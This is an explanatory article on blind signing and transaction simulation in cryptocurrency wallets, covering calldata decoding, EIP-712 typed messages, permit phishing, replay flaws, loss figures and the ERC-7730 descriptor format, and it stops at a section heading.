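# Blind signing and transaction simulation in cryptocurrency wallets

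## What a wallet asks a person to approve

A cryptocurrency wallet is a program or device that a person uses to control assets on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. To move the assets, the person approves a request and the wallet produces a digital signature, which the network accepts as proof of consent. Often the request appears on screen as code that few people can read, and approving it without understanding it is called blind signing. One remedy is transaction simulation, which runs the transaction on a copy of the current ledger before the person signs, to predict its effects.

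In *Clear Signing*, an Ethereum Foundation announcement, Bruikman (2026) called blind signing a structural flaw that has contributed to billions of dollars in user losses, including the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit. Bruikman wrote that the final step of a major theft is often a person confirming something they cannot understand, rather than a bug in the code. Most of the standards and cases come from Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs general-purpose programs, so its vocabulary is the most useful to know.

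### Keys, accounts and contracts

A person controls an ordinary Ethereum account with a private key, a secret number that software usually generates at random. The software computes a public key from the private key, and an address from the public key. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's developer documentation, the address is the last 20 bytes of a hash of the public key. A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length, computed from data of any length. Anyone can know an address and send money to it, but nobody can work back from it to the private key. The assets are entries on the ledger rather than contents of the wallet, and the owner holds only the key.

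A signature is a value computed from the private key and one particular piece of data. Other people can check which account it came from without learning the key. A valid signature proves that the key was used to sign exactly that data, but not that the key's owner understood it.

A smart contract is an account with no private key. It is a program stored at its own address on the blockchain, where it can hold and move assets. It runs only when a transaction reaches it, and its code determines what happens. Lending services and token exchanges run as smart contracts, and so do most tokens. A token's contract typically keeps a table of who owns how much.

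The code of a deployed contract cannot change, which makes bugs hard to fix. Developers get around this with a proxy contract, a method described in *Proxy Upgrade Pattern*, a guide from OpenZeppelin, which publishes widely used contract code. Users call the proxy, whose address stays the same, and the proxy forwards each call to a second contract that holds the logic. To upgrade the service, a developer points the proxy at a different logic contract. The proxy forwards calls with an operation named delegatecall, which runs the logic contract's code with control over the proxy's storage and funds. Whoever can redirect the proxy therefore decides what every later call to its address will do.

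Companies that hold large sums usually want more than one person's consent, so they use a multisig, a wallet that acts only when a set number of its owners have signed. Safe's popular multisig is a smart contract that stores a list of owners and a threshold, such as three out of five. When someone submits a transaction, the contract computes its hash, checks that each signature comes from a current owner, counts the valid approvals, and executes the transaction if the count meets the threshold. Each transaction also has a field that selects either an ordinary call or a delegatecall. An owner who approves a delegatecall agrees to let another contract's code run with full access to the multisig's storage and balance. The Bybit theft depended on this field.

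### Kinds of wallet

An account exists on the ledger, and a wallet is the tool for using it. A software wallet is a browser extension or phone app that keeps the key on an everyday device, alongside other programs. A hardware wallet is a separate device that stores the key and signs internally, without ever releasing the key.

A hardware wallet's ability to protect its owner from a tampered request depends largely on its screen. The wallet survey *SoK* (2024) describes devices from Trezor, Ledger and others that display the transaction's data so that the owner can verify it. An early Ledger Nano and the BitBox protected the key just as well but had no screen. The Nano's owner could not check what the device was signing, while the BitBox sent each request to the owner's phone for confirmation.

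Each owner of a multisig signs with their own software or hardware wallet, but typically all of them read the proposed transaction on the same web page.

Customers of an exchange mostly hold no keys. The company builds their withdrawals on its servers and signs them with its own keys. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, point out that such a company can lose funds even while its keys stay safe, because an attacker who controls a service with permission to request signatures can obtain a genuine signature on the wrong transaction. Their work was motivated by the October 2026 theft from Binance, in which the exchange's early investigation found no evidence of leaked keys.

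### The path of one request

Suppose someone wants to swap 100 USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, for ether, Ethereum's own currency, on a trading website.

The website builds the request, filling in a destination (the exchange's contract), an amount of ether to send (here zero), fee limits, a counter that stops the same transaction from running twice, and a data field. The data field specifies which of the contract's functions to run and with what values. The person typed "100" and clicked a button, and everything else came from the site. Anyone who controls the site, its servers, the outside code it loads, or the browser it runs in can change those fields. *Introduction to ERC-7730*, from Sourcify, a project that verifies the source code of contracts, describes the request's route to the wallet as a supply chain in which one compromised step is enough to deliver a malicious request.

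The application then sends the request to the wallet, which displays it. *SecureSign* (2025), a design for mobile wallets, lists tampering between the application's request and the user's approval as a separate threat. It proposes that the wallet parse the transaction independently and show the result, instead of repeating the application's description. This helps as long as the wallet itself is sound, but malware on a laptop can alter what a software wallet shows. A hardware wallet's screen is much harder to tamper with, but the device still receives its input from the laptop, and a request changed there looks like any other.

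The person then approves by clicking or by pressing a button on the device. No data changes at this step, but an attacker can manipulate the person's beliefs, for example through a fake support agent or a copy of a well-known site.

The wallet next encodes the request as a string of bytes, hashes it to a 256-bit digest, and signs the digest with the private key. *EIP 712* (Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans), the standard for signing structured messages, divides a signature scheme into a hashing algorithm and a signing algorithm. With a good hash function, the same input always gives the same digest, and nobody can find a different input that matches it. If someone alters even one byte after signing, the signature no longer matches the account, so any tampering has to happen before then.

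Software can work with a digest easily, but a person cannot tell from it what they are approving. Snake Charmers' *web3.py Patterns*, written by the developers of a Python library for Ethereum, explains that the digest of a harmless message and the digest of a message that hands over someone's tokens both look like random bytes. A device that receives only a digest from the computer cannot display the original content, because the content cannot be recovered from the digest. In the withdrawal system that Syed and colleagues propose, each signer therefore recomputes the digest from bytes it has already decoded and checked, and does not trust a digest supplied on its own.

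Last, the signed transaction enters a pool of pending transactions, and a validator, one of the computers that maintain the ledger, includes it in a block and runs it. Nobody can change the signed bytes at this point, but their effect depends on the state of the ledger when the transaction runs. Prices can change, other people's transactions may run first, and if the destination is a proxy, its owner may have replaced its code since the person checked it.

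After a short while the block becomes "finalized". According to the Ethereum documentation page *Transactions*, only an attack on the network costing many billions of dollars could change it after that. This is the main reason a confirmed transaction is usually irreversible, since no bank or card company can recall it. A recipient can choose to send the money back, and the issuers of some tokens can freeze balances, but a victim has no right to either.

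Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, distinguish on-chain signing, which authorises a transaction, from off-chain signing, in which a person signs a message that the network does not execute immediately. Site logins, some permissions to spend tokens, and approvals by a multisig's owners all work off-chain. Off-chain signing has no fee and can look trivial, but whoever receives the signature may be able to use it later to move assets. Qin and Duan note that users cannot easily trace what such a message will eventually do.

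### Blind signing, clear signing and blind signatures

Blind signing is approving a transaction or message whose content the signer cannot read on the screen where they approve it. Someone who reads a summary on a laptop and then approves the transaction on a hardware wallet that shows only a hash has still signed blind, because the summary and the hash may belong to different transactions. Ledger's *Blind Signing* (2026), a glossary entry from the hardware wallet maker, describes the typical case, in which the device cannot decode the request and displays a generic notice such as "Data Present".

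Clear signing means showing the signer, in readable form before approval, what the exact data to be signed will do. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024), the draft standard for describing transactions in plain language, equates it more narrowly with properly validating a transaction on a hardware wallet's screen. The broader definition also covers software wallets, but a compromised computer can falsify their display.

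Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) argues that people who see neatly labelled fields full of technical values are still effectively signing blind if they can't tell what the values mean. That seems right as a description of the danger, but it makes blind signing depend on the reader as well as the screen, since a contract developer may understand values that a customer does not.

Despite the similar name, a "blind signature" is a different thing from blind signing. It is a cryptographic technique introduced in Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* (1983), in which one party disguises a message, a second signs it without seeing it, and the first removes the disguise and keeps a valid signature. The process is like stamping a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the mark transfers to the ballot inside. *RFC 9474*, which specifies a modern version, states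 that the signing server learns nothing about the message. The technique hides the message on purpose, to protect someone else's privacy, whereas in blind signing the signer's ignorance is an unintended result of the design and the signer bears any loss.

### Why blind signing became normal

Any developer can publish a contract with custom functions. When a wallet first encounters one, it has the bytes but not the information needed to interpret them. Even a familiar function name can mislead. Trail of Bits gives the example of a standard token transfer function, which moves the stated amount for most tokens but deducts a fee from it for some.

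Makers designed hardware wallets for simple transfers of value, as Ledger acknowledges, when there was little to show beyond an amount and an address. The screens were small and the software minimal, which was good for security. When smart contracts spread, these devices could sign the new transactions long before they could show users what those transactions would do.

Ledger tried adding a plugin for each application, but engineers have to build and maintain each one. Trail of Bits counted fewer than 200 dedicated Ledger apps in June 2025, many of them simple wallets. Software wallets often did little better, despite having larger screens and more computing power, and Sourcify complains that many of them skip even basic decoding. People who refused to sign unreadable data often could not use the service.

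### Three questions about any request

A signer who wants to be safe needs good answers to three questions. Each of them can go wrong alone.

1. Is the data shown the data being signed? It isn't when a compromised web page displays a routine transfer while sending the hardware wallet a different transaction.
2. What will that data do? A signer gets this wrong when a malicious contract labels a function "claim reward" and the function takes the caller's tokens.
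3. Is that what the signer wants? It isn't when someone reads correctly that 1,000 USDC will go to a certain address, and approves because a fraudster has persuaded them that the address belongs to their bank.

Other industries also have to protect the integrity of what a person approves. Syed and colleagues cite the European payment rules, which require the code that authorises a bank payment to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to stop working if either changes. An Ethereum signature is bound just as tightly to the bytes being signed, but nothing ties it to the words the person read.

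To tell what a transaction will do, a person has to know the contract and often the current state of the ledger. A hardware wallet can accurately display the raw data being signed without helping its owner understand the effect. The wallet also can't simply rely on the list of functions that a contract publishes. Ledger's *Clear Signing overview* warns that a malicious contract can publish a deceptive list.

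The third question has no purely technical answer because it depends partly on what the signer intends. A wallet can warn that an address is new or appears in fraud reports, but it cannot determine whom the person meant to pay. Syed and colleagues therefore exclude cases where customers knowingly approve an attacker's address from their protocol's guarantees.

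## Reading the raw request

When a wallet has no description of a contract call, it can still display the call's data field, known as calldata. A reader who knows the encoding rules can decode these bytes by hand. Doing this once is worthwhile because it shows which information is in the bytes and which must be looked up in the contract's code or on the ledger.

### A transfer of 100 USDT

Suppose someone wants to send a friend 100 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. USDT's contract follows ERC-20, the standard set of functions for interchangeable tokens on Ethereum, so it has a function named `transfer` that takes a recipient and an amount. The wallet receives this calldata, written in hexadecimal, where two digits make one byte:

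```
a9059cbb
000000000000000000000000b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0b0
0000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000000005f5e100
```

The first line is the function selector, four bytes that identify the contract function to run. The other two lines are arguments of 32 bytes each, which makes 68 bytes in all. The line breaks are for legibility, and the wallet receives one unbroken string.

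Solidity is the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, and its encoding rules, the *Contract ABI Specification*, explain how software derives the selector. The software writes out the function's name and parameter types without spaces, as in `transfer(address,uint256)`, hashes that text with the Keccak-256 algorithm, and keeps the first four bytes. (A `uint256` is a whole number from 0 to 2^256 − 1.) The hash can't be reversed, so a reader has to look up `a9059cbb` in the contract's ABI, the published list of its functions and their parameter types, or in a public database of known selectors.

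The first argument is the recipient. An address takes up 20 bytes, so 12 zero bytes fill the rest of the slot. The second argument is the amount, and `5f5e100` in hexadecimal is 100,000,000 in decimal. Contracts work in whole numbers, and USDT's contract counts in millionths of a token, so 100,000,000 units are 100 USDT. The calldata doesn't include the number of decimals, so the reader has to know already that USDT uses six. For a token with 18 decimals, the same bytes would move one ten-billionth of a token.

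The fields around the calldata don't help much. The destination is the USDT contract and the ether amount is zero, so a wallet that showed only those two fields would appear to be sending zero ether to an address that isn't the friend's.

Solidity's specification describes the encoding as "not self describing", so a decoder needs the list of types from somewhere else. The same 32 bytes could be an amount, a date or a serial number. Bloemen and colleagues point out that even `transfer(address,uint256)` is ambiguous. The number is an amount in an ordinary token's contract, but it can be an item's identifier in a contract for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which are unique digital items.

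### An unlimited approval

ERC-20 also lets an owner give another address an allowance, a standing permission to move up to a set number of the owner's tokens. The function for this is `approve(address,uint256)`, and a request for the largest possible allowance looks like this:

```
095ea7b3
000000000000000000000000c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0c0
ffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffffff
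```

The address is now the spender, the party that receives the permission. The amount is 2^256 − 1, a 78-digit number. No account could ever hold that many tokens, so in practice the allowance has no limit.

This transaction moves no tokens, so it is easy to underestimate. The spender takes them later by calling `transferFrom`. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* that the standard doesn't restrict who the spender is. The spender can be a trading service's contract or a thief's ordinary account, and it can send the tokens to any address without further approval from the owner. Of the 5,000 phishing transactions they collected and checked, 2,569 abused such allowances or similar permissions over NFTs.

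The transfer and the approval have the same length and layout. Someone skimming the hexadecimal might not notice that one request sends a friend 100 dollars and the other lets someone else take the owner's whole USDT balance, plus any USDT the owner receives while the allowance stands.

### What correct decoding leaves out

Correctly decoding a call shows which function the contract is supposed to run and with what values, but not what that function does. The contract's developer can give a function any name and put any code behind it.

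Chen and colleagues show a contract with a function named `SecurityUpdate`. Scammers posing as the victim's wallet ask the victim to run it, as if it were a software update. The function forwards any ether it receives to the scammer. The contract also has a `withdraw` function, which seems to offer a way to get the ether back but rejects everyone except the scammer with an insulting message. Other contracts in their collection used names such as `Claim`, `ClaimRewards` and `ConnectWallet`. The researchers found these scams by looking for calls to functions with such names that sent ether to a contract with no published source code and left no entries in its log. A careful user could apply part of that rule by hand, since there is rarely a good reason to pay ether to claim a reward.

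Sometimes the contract is legitimate and the names are accurate, but a single value makes the request dangerous. Chen and colleagues describe a scam on Blur, a large NFT marketplace. The seller signs an order to sell an NFT for 5 ether, but the scammer has set the order's fee to 100% and named himself as its recipient. The scammer pays the 5 ether, Blur's contract sends all of it back to him as the fee, and the seller gets nothing. Every field of the order decodes correctly, but to spot the problem, the seller would have to find the fee among the other parameters and understand how the contract uses it.

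Addresses are hard to check even when they are the only thing that matters. Wallets often shorten them to the first and last few characters, and scammers generate addresses that match at both ends. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the exchange Binance sent 10 million USDT to the correct address. A scammer created a lookalike address and used a fake token to plant it in the exchange's transfer history. Binance then sent 20 million real USDT to the lookalike.

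#### Selectors that several functions share

Four bytes allow 2^32 selectors, about 4.3 billion, and two functions with different names can share one. Sourcify's *Spam or Legit?*, an October 2025 analysis, counted these collisions in a database of 4.7 million function, event and error names. It found 2,789 selectors with more than one name, of which 2,740 had exactly two.

If each of 4.7 million names received a random selector, about 2,600 pairs would match by coincidence, so chance could account for most of what Sourcify found. Chance is a less likely explanation for the matches with well-known selectors. The database has eight names each for `a9059cbb`, the selector of `transfer`, and `095ea7b3`, the selector of `approve`. They include `fakeTransfer_4570999670(bytes)`, which somebody evidently made up to match. A computer can quickly find such a name by trying one number after another.

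A wallet that relies on a public database may therefore display the wrong name. Sourcify keeps a short list of well-known functions and by default hides other names that share their four-byte selectors. This protects the label "transfer" from spam, but it can't confirm that an unfamiliar contract runs the ordinary `transfer` when it receives that selector.

An attacker has little need for a collision, because it is simpler to write a contract with a function actually named `transfer` and put other code inside it. In 2025, Bybit's signers approved data that decoded as a call to a function named `transfer`.

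RareSkills' *Understanding the Function Selector in Solidity* (2024) explains that identifying functions by four bytes is a convention that Ethereum's own rules don't require. Some developers use a single byte instead to save on fees, and a catch-all function reads that byte to select which code to run. A contract could therefore accept calldata that looks exactly like a token transfer and process it as something else.

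#### Published ABIs

Using the contract's own ABI avoids guesswork about collisions, but the developer writes the names in it and, as Ledger warns, can make them deceptive. Verification services reduce part of this risk by compiling the source code a developer has submitted and comparing the result with the code on the blockchain. A match is good evidence that the ABI belongs to the contract, and it lets experts read the code, but the names may still be deceptive.

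The ABI of a proxy contract may list little more than the functions for managing the proxy, while the functions that users call are in the logic contract behind it. A decoder therefore has to identify the logic contract the proxy currently uses and fetch that contract's ABI.

#### Calls inside calls

Addresses and numbers fit into fixed slots of 32 bytes. Text, lists and raw bytes can be any length, so the encoding puts a pointer in the slot and the content further along. Solidity's specification gives the example of a call to a function `sam` with the text "dave", the value true and the list [1, 2, 3]. The first slot holds 96 because the content for "dave" begins 96 bytes after the start of the arguments. The decoder finds the length there, 4, followed by the bytes `64617665`, which are the codes for the four letters. The whole call takes 292 bytes.

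The function declares this parameter as `bytes`, a type for raw data of any kind, so a decoder cannot determine from the encoding that `64617665` is a name. Those four bytes could also be the selector of a function that takes no arguments, and a longer field could hold a contract call with its own selector and arguments.

Contract calls often contain other calls. A multisig receives the call it will run as raw bytes. Other contracts accept a batch of calls, each of which may contain further ones. To read such a request, a person decodes the outermost call, finds the address that the inner call will go to, gets the ABI for that address, and repeats the process for the inner call. A wallet that decodes only the first layer may correctly report that the user is calling a function named `execute` with 500 bytes of data, without showing what the inner calls do.

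### Messages without structure

The oldest method for signing an off-chain message is `eth_sign`, which signs whatever bytes the application supplies. Ethereum's developers discovered early that this was dangerous.

A transaction is also a string of bytes once the wallet has encoded it. Bloemen and colleagues explain that Ethereum originally encoded transactions but left messages as they were. Each method worked on its own, but nothing prevented a message from being identical to an encoded transaction. A malicious site could take a transaction that emptied the user's account and present its bytes as a message. The user would sign it thinking they were logging in, and the network would accept the signature for the transaction.

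The fix was to put the same text in front of every message. With `personal_sign`, the wallet signs the hash of `\x19Ethereum Signed Message:\n` followed by the message's length and the message itself. `\x19` is a single byte with the hexadecimal value 19. No encoded transaction began with that byte, so a signature on a message could no longer be used as a signature on a transaction.

This small change caused an argument because the format looks ambiguous. If the text after the prefix starts with "42a", the message might be 42 bytes long and begin with "a", or 4 bytes long and begin with "2a". The total length shows which reading is correct, so no two messages collide, but Trezor did not implement the format as written because it was awkward.

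`eth_sign` remained alongside the newer method. Qin and Duan list it as having no prefix. They note that Ethereum's developers have deprecated it and that no application or wallet should use it.

The prefix prevents one kind of misuse but doesn't make the message any more readable. A user can read "Log in to Example" but not a 32-byte hash, which is what OpenSea, then the leading NFT marketplace, used for sale orders for some time. *With Trail to Follow* (Yang, Liu and Wu, 2023) describes how attackers exploited this. An attacker copied a seller's listing, changed the price to zero, computed the hash of the altered order and got the seller to sign it on a phishing site. The seller's wallet showed only hexadecimal. With the signature, the attacker could submit a matching purchase order and take the NFT for nothing.

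Signing readable text can also be risky. Qin and Duan cite research on websites that let people log in by signing a message. If the message doesn't name the site it is meant for, and the site's server doesn't check, a fake site can get a login message from the real one, have the victim sign it, and use the signature to enter the victim's account.

### Typed data

EIP-712, the standard for structured messages, gives each part of a message a name and a type. A wallet can then show a list of labelled fields in place of a single block of bytes. According to *WalletProbe* (2025), a framework for testing browser wallets, applications should request these signatures with a method named `eth_signTypedData_v4`. The key signs this digest:

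```
keccak256( 0x1901 ‖ domainSeparator ‖ hashStruct(message) )
```

The symbol ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end. They are 2, 32 and 32 bytes long, so the wallet computes the final hash from 66 bytes, however long the message is.

The two bytes `0x1901` distinguish typed data from everything else the key might sign. The first byte, `0x19`, distinguishes it from a transaction, as it does in `personal_sign`. The second byte, `0x01`, distinguishes it from a `personal_sign` message, whose second byte is the letter E.

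The last part, `hashStruct(message)`, is a hash of the content. The wallet writes out the structure of the message as text, for example `Mail(address from,address to,string contents)`, and hashes it. It then appends the values to this hash, each encoded in 32 bytes, and hashes the result. Text and raw bytes may not fit into 32 bytes, so the wallet uses their hashes instead.

Typed data has an advantage over calldata because, under EIP-712, the field names are part of what the key signs. A function selector in calldata depends on the function's name and parameter types, but not the parameters' names. If a scammer renamed the `spender` field in a genuine EIP-712 message to `prizeWinner`, the hash would change and the genuine contract would reject the signature. However, a scammer who controls the contract that checks the signature can still choose any labels.

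#### The domain and replay attacks

Two applications might both use a message like `Transfer(address from,address to,uint256 amount)`. Without further protection, a signature meant for one would also work in the other. Reusing a valid signature where the signer didn't intend it is called a replay attack.

The `domainSeparator` prevents several versions of this. It is a hash of up to five fields that identify where the signature is valid:

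- `name` is the application's name, and `version` is its version, so a signature for an old version doesn't work in a new one.
- `chainId` is the number of the blockchain. Many networks run the same contracts as Ethereum, sometimes at the same addresses.
- `verifyingContract` is the address of the contract that will check the signature, which rules out a copy of the same contract run by someone else.
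- `salt` is an arbitrary value for telling domains apart when the other fields can't.

Developers leave out the fields they don't need, and mistakes here are common. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One Signature, Multiple Payments*, read 1,419 security audits from 37 companies and found 108 that described replay problems. In one, auditors of the Biconomy project noticed that its code left the chain's number out of the signed data. If the developers had put the same code on two blockchains, a signature for one would have worked on the other.

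The researchers then built a detection tool and ran it on 15,383 contracts that check signatures. It flagged 1,739 of them, including 19.63% of those on Ethereum. When the researchers checked a random sample of 500 contracts by hand, about 18% of the tool's warnings were wrong, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. The flagged contracts held only $4.76 million in total, which suggests the flaw is widespread mainly among contracts that hold little money.

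A domain can't stop someone from submitting the same signature twice to the same contract. Bloemen and colleagues leave that to the developer, who has to make the contract refuse a message it has already accepted, and some developers forget. Wang and colleagues cite AzukiDAO, an NFT project that lost $69,000 in July 2023 because its contract didn't check whether a signature had already been used. They also describe a contract that recorded every used signature but never checked the record. The signer can't see such a flaw in the message.

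The domain gives limited protection against phishing because the website that asks for the signature supplies the domain fields along with the message. A phishing site can fill in the fields of a genuine token, and the signature will be valid for that token, which is what the thief wants. Bloemen and colleagues suggest that wallets could use the fields to warn people or refuse to sign. At a minimum, they recommend that a wallet refuse to sign when the chain number doesn't match the active network.

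### A permit, field by field

The permit is the typed message that thieves have exploited most. An ERC-20 contract identifies the owner of the tokens by who sent the `approve` transaction, so a person who wants to use their tokens in an application has to send two transactions, one to approve and one to use the service, and needs ether to pay for both. Lundfall (2020) proposed the permit in *ERC-2612* to solve this problem. The owner signs a message that grants the allowance, and somebody else can deliver it to the token's contract.

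The domain of the message names the token, the blockchain and the address of the token's contract. The message has five fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `owner` | the signer's address | The account whose tokens the permission covers |
| `spender` | another address | The account or contract that may move them |
| `value` | 100000000 | The size of the allowance in the token's smallest unit (100 tokens if there are six decimals) |
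| `nonce` | 0 | A counter that the token's contract keeps for each owner |
| `deadline` | 1798761600 | The last moment at which the contract will accept the permit, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here the beginning of 2027) |

When someone submits the permit, the token's contract checks that the deadline hasn't passed, that the nonce matches its own counter for the owner, and that the signature is the owner's. If all three checks pass, it sets the allowance to `value` and increases the counter by one. The same permit can't be used again because its nonce no longer matches the counter.

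Any address can submit the permit to the contract, and whoever submits it pays the fee. This is convenient for both honest services and thieves. A phishing site shows the victim a request that costs nothing to sign, and the victim's wallet returns a 65-byte signature to the site. At this point, the victim's account has no new transaction on the blockchain, and a tool that lists allowances wouldn't show a new one, because the permit hasn't been submitted to the token's contract yet.

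The thief now has what Lundfall calls "a free option to submit or withhold the Permit" and can wait until the balance grows. The deadline limits the wait, but the application sets the deadline and can choose the largest possible number, so that the permit practically never expires. When ready, the thief submits the permit and takes the tokens with `transferFrom`, possibly in the same transaction, and there is usually no visible sign before the theft.

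A victim can still cancel the permit by using up its nonce before the thief submits it. They do this by signing and submitting another permit with the same nonce and a value of zero. An ordinary `approve` transaction that sets the allowance to zero wouldn't help, because it doesn't use up the nonce, so the thief's permit would remain valid.

Not all permits have the same fields. Lundfall mentions that the token Dai had its own version first, which replaces the amount with a field named `allowed`. If `allowed` is true, the spender gets an unlimited allowance, and the message shows no amount that might raise suspicion. Another token, Stake, copied Dai's format but changed the meaning of the expiry date. In Dai it is the deadline for submitting the permit, but in Stake the allowance itself ends on that date, so a reader used to one token would misread the date in the other.

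### What signature phishing costs

Scam Sniffer, a group that tracks phishing sites for cryptocurrency users, estimated in December 2025 that 106,106 victims had lost a total of $83.85 million that year by signing malicious requests on phishing sites. Its estimates for earlier years were $494 million and 332,000 victims in 2024, and $295 million in 2023.

These totals combine permits, approvals, direct transfers and other requests, and Scam Sniffer doesn't give a separate total for permits. It does break down the 11 thefts of at least $1 million. Permits accounted for three of them and $8.72 million, or 38% of the money lost in the large cases. That category includes permits for Permit2, a shared contract that manages allowances for many tokens. The biggest theft of the year, $6.5 million in September, began with a permit signature.

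The fall in losses is hard to interpret. Scam Sniffer observed that phishing rises and falls with market activity, and the worst quarter for phishing in 2025 was also the one in which the price of ether rose most. It also warned that some criminals may have moved to methods it can't track, such as stealing private keys. Its figures are a lower bound because they include only thefts it could trace to known phishing tools. They leave out attacks like the one on Bybit, which cost about 17 times as much as all the signature phishing Scam Sniffer counted in 2025.

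A 2025 upgrade to Ethereum introduced EIP-7702, which lets an ordinary account run contract code. Attackers soon used it to bundle several harmful operations behind one signature, and took $2.54 million in two large thefts that August.

Older research suggests that permits attracted criminals out of proportion to their use. Chen and colleagues examined Ethereum transactions from the end of December 2022 to late October 2023 and classified 46.22% of permit transactions as phishing, compared with 4.97% of approvals. Legitimate use of permits may well have grown since then, so the share could be quite different now. Their estimate of total losses over those ten months, $341.9 million, is higher than Scam Sniffer's for the whole of 2023, partly because they also counted losses from lookalike addresses.

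Most victims lose fairly small sums, with an average of $790 in Scam Sniffer's 2025 data. Thieves often use ready-made kits called drainers, which supply the code that generates the malicious requests. Check Point Research followed one, Inferno Drainer, whose operators had announced its closure in late 2023. Contracts from that year were still working in 2025, and in six months thieves used the kit to steal at least $9 million from more than 30,000 wallets, an average of about $300 each.

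### Raw bytes in a typed message

An EIP-712 message is only as readable as its fields. A field can have the type `bytes`, which holds raw data of any length. The wallet receives and can display all of this data, but nothing indicates what it represents.

The owners of a Safe multisig, for example, sign a message with labelled fields for the destination, the amount of ether and the type of call. Another field, `data`, contains the complete calldata of the transaction that the multisig will run. To know what they are approving, an owner has to decode that field in the same way as the USDT transfer above, including any calls inside it.

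Many people would struggle to read a request even if it weren't shown as raw bytes. Qin and Duan rate typed data as more readable than the two older methods, but still only moderately readable, because wallets typically display its technical structure unchanged. In a permit, users see a long address nobody recognises, an amount without a decimal point and a deadline in seconds.

### Bitcoin and Solana

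A typical Bitcoin payment has no calldata. It spends coins the owner received earlier and assigns an amount to each of one or more addresses. The recipient and the amount are nearly everything there is to know about an ordinary payment, and a hardware wallet can show both on its screen, but people can still be tricked into signing the wrong payment.

Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes an October 2026 attack on users of Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet that relies on outside servers for information about pending payments. When a user sent a payment, a malicious server held it back and reported a different one that sent the money to the attacker. The false payment had no valid signature, but Electrum didn't check signatures on pending payments. To the user, the false payment looked like their own, stuck because the fee was too low. If they clicked the button to raise the fee, the wallet signed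 the attacker's version.

Two users reported the attack. One noticed the change before signing, and the other lost money. In both cases the attacker's address ended in the same four characters as the correct one. Anyone who compared the full address could have seen that the recipient was wrong, and a hardware wallet would have displayed the address again on a separate screen. Electrum fixed the flaw in its October 24 release.

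Solana, another large blockchain that runs general-purpose programs, falls between Bitcoin and Ethereum in how readable its raw transactions are. A Solana transaction is a list of instructions. Each one identifies a program, lists the accounts it will use, marks which of them it may change, and includes raw data. A reader can therefore see in advance which accounts the transaction can affect, which Ethereum calldata doesn't allow. Most ordinary tokens also share a single program, so a wallet that can decode one token transfer can decode nearly all of them.

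A Solana wallet can't interpret a transaction's raw data without a description of the program, and a program can call other programs while it runs. When the wallet encounters an unfamiliar program, it can show which accounts are involved but needs outside information to explain what will happen to them.

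## Describing a transaction in plain language

A wallet can get the outside information it lacks from a file called a descriptor, which specifies how to display calls to a particular contract or typed messages of a particular kind. On Ethereum, the main format for descriptors is ERC-7730, a draft standard that Ledger started in 2024 and developers from several organisations now maintain.

The descriptor stays outside the transaction. Developers can therefore describe a contract already in use without redeploying it, as an ethereum.org tutorial, *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, points out. But the signature doesn't cover the descriptor, so the network can't detect tampering with it.

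### A descriptor for the USDT transfer

A minimal descriptor for the transfer of 100 USDT decoded earlier could look like this. (A real file also states which version of the format it uses.)

```json
{
  "context": {
    "contract": {
      "deployments": [
        { "address": "0xdAC17F958D2ee523a2206206994597C13D831ec7",
          "chainId": 1 }
      ]
    }
  },
  "metadata": {
    "contractName": "Tether USD",
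    "owner": "Tether Limited"
  },
  "display": {
    "formats": {
      "transfer(address recipient,uint256 amount)": {
        "intent": "Send",
        "interpolatedIntent": "Send {amount} to {recipient}",
        "fields": [
          { "label": "Amount", "path": "amount",
            "format": "tokenAmount",
            "params": { "tokenPath": "@.to" } },
          { "label": "To", "path": "recipient",
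            "format": "addressName" }
        ]
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The `context` section specifies which contract the descriptor applies to. Chain 1 is Ethereum, and the address belongs to USDT's contract. Castillo and colleagues require a wallet to check both before it uses anything else in the file. If a scammer's contract at another address has its own `transfer` function, this descriptor doesn't apply to it, even though the selector is the same.

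The `metadata` section holds constants, such as the names of the contract and its owner. It can also map codes to words for the wallet to display. For example, a lending service might use 1 for a stable interest rate and 2 for a variable one.

The `display` section has an entry for each function. In each entry, `intent` is a short label for the action, and `fields` lists the values to show, with a label and format for each. The optional `interpolatedIntent` is a sentence with placeholders for the values.

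When the request to send 100 USDT arrives, the wallet goes through these steps:

1. It compares the transaction's chain and destination with the context. Both match.
2. It removes the parameter names from the function's entry, which leaves `transfer(address,uint256)`. The selector for that text is `a9059cbb`, the same as in the calldata.
3. It decodes the two arguments, which are the friend's address and the number 100,000,000.
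4. The `tokenAmount` format tells it that the number is an amount of some token, and `@.to` identifies the token as the one whose contract the transaction is calling. The wallet looks up that token's symbol and its number of decimals, divides by a million, and gets "100 USDT".
5. The `addressName` format tells it to look for a trusted name for the recipient. This could come from the user's own contacts or from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which links readable names to addresses. If the wallet finds no name, it uses the address.
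6. It fills the gaps and displays "Send 100 USDT to 0xb0b0…b0b0".

The Tether descriptor that Sourcify reproduces from the public registry is much like this one but has no sentence template, so a wallet shows the action, the amount and the recipient on separate lines.

For a typed message, the wallet checks the domain and then hashes the message's whole structure, including the field names. This hash must match the hash of the structure in the descriptor. With a suitable descriptor, the wallet shows the amount in a permit with its decimal point and the deadline as a date.

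A descriptor can't contain a program. According to Sourcify, wallets should be small, isolated devices, and running arbitrary outside code would make them much harder to secure. As a result, some contracts can't be described well. In *EIP-7730*, the proposal's public discussion thread, Castillo (lcastillo-ledger) gave the example of contracts that pack their data in unusual ways.

### Amounts, nested calls and other hard cases

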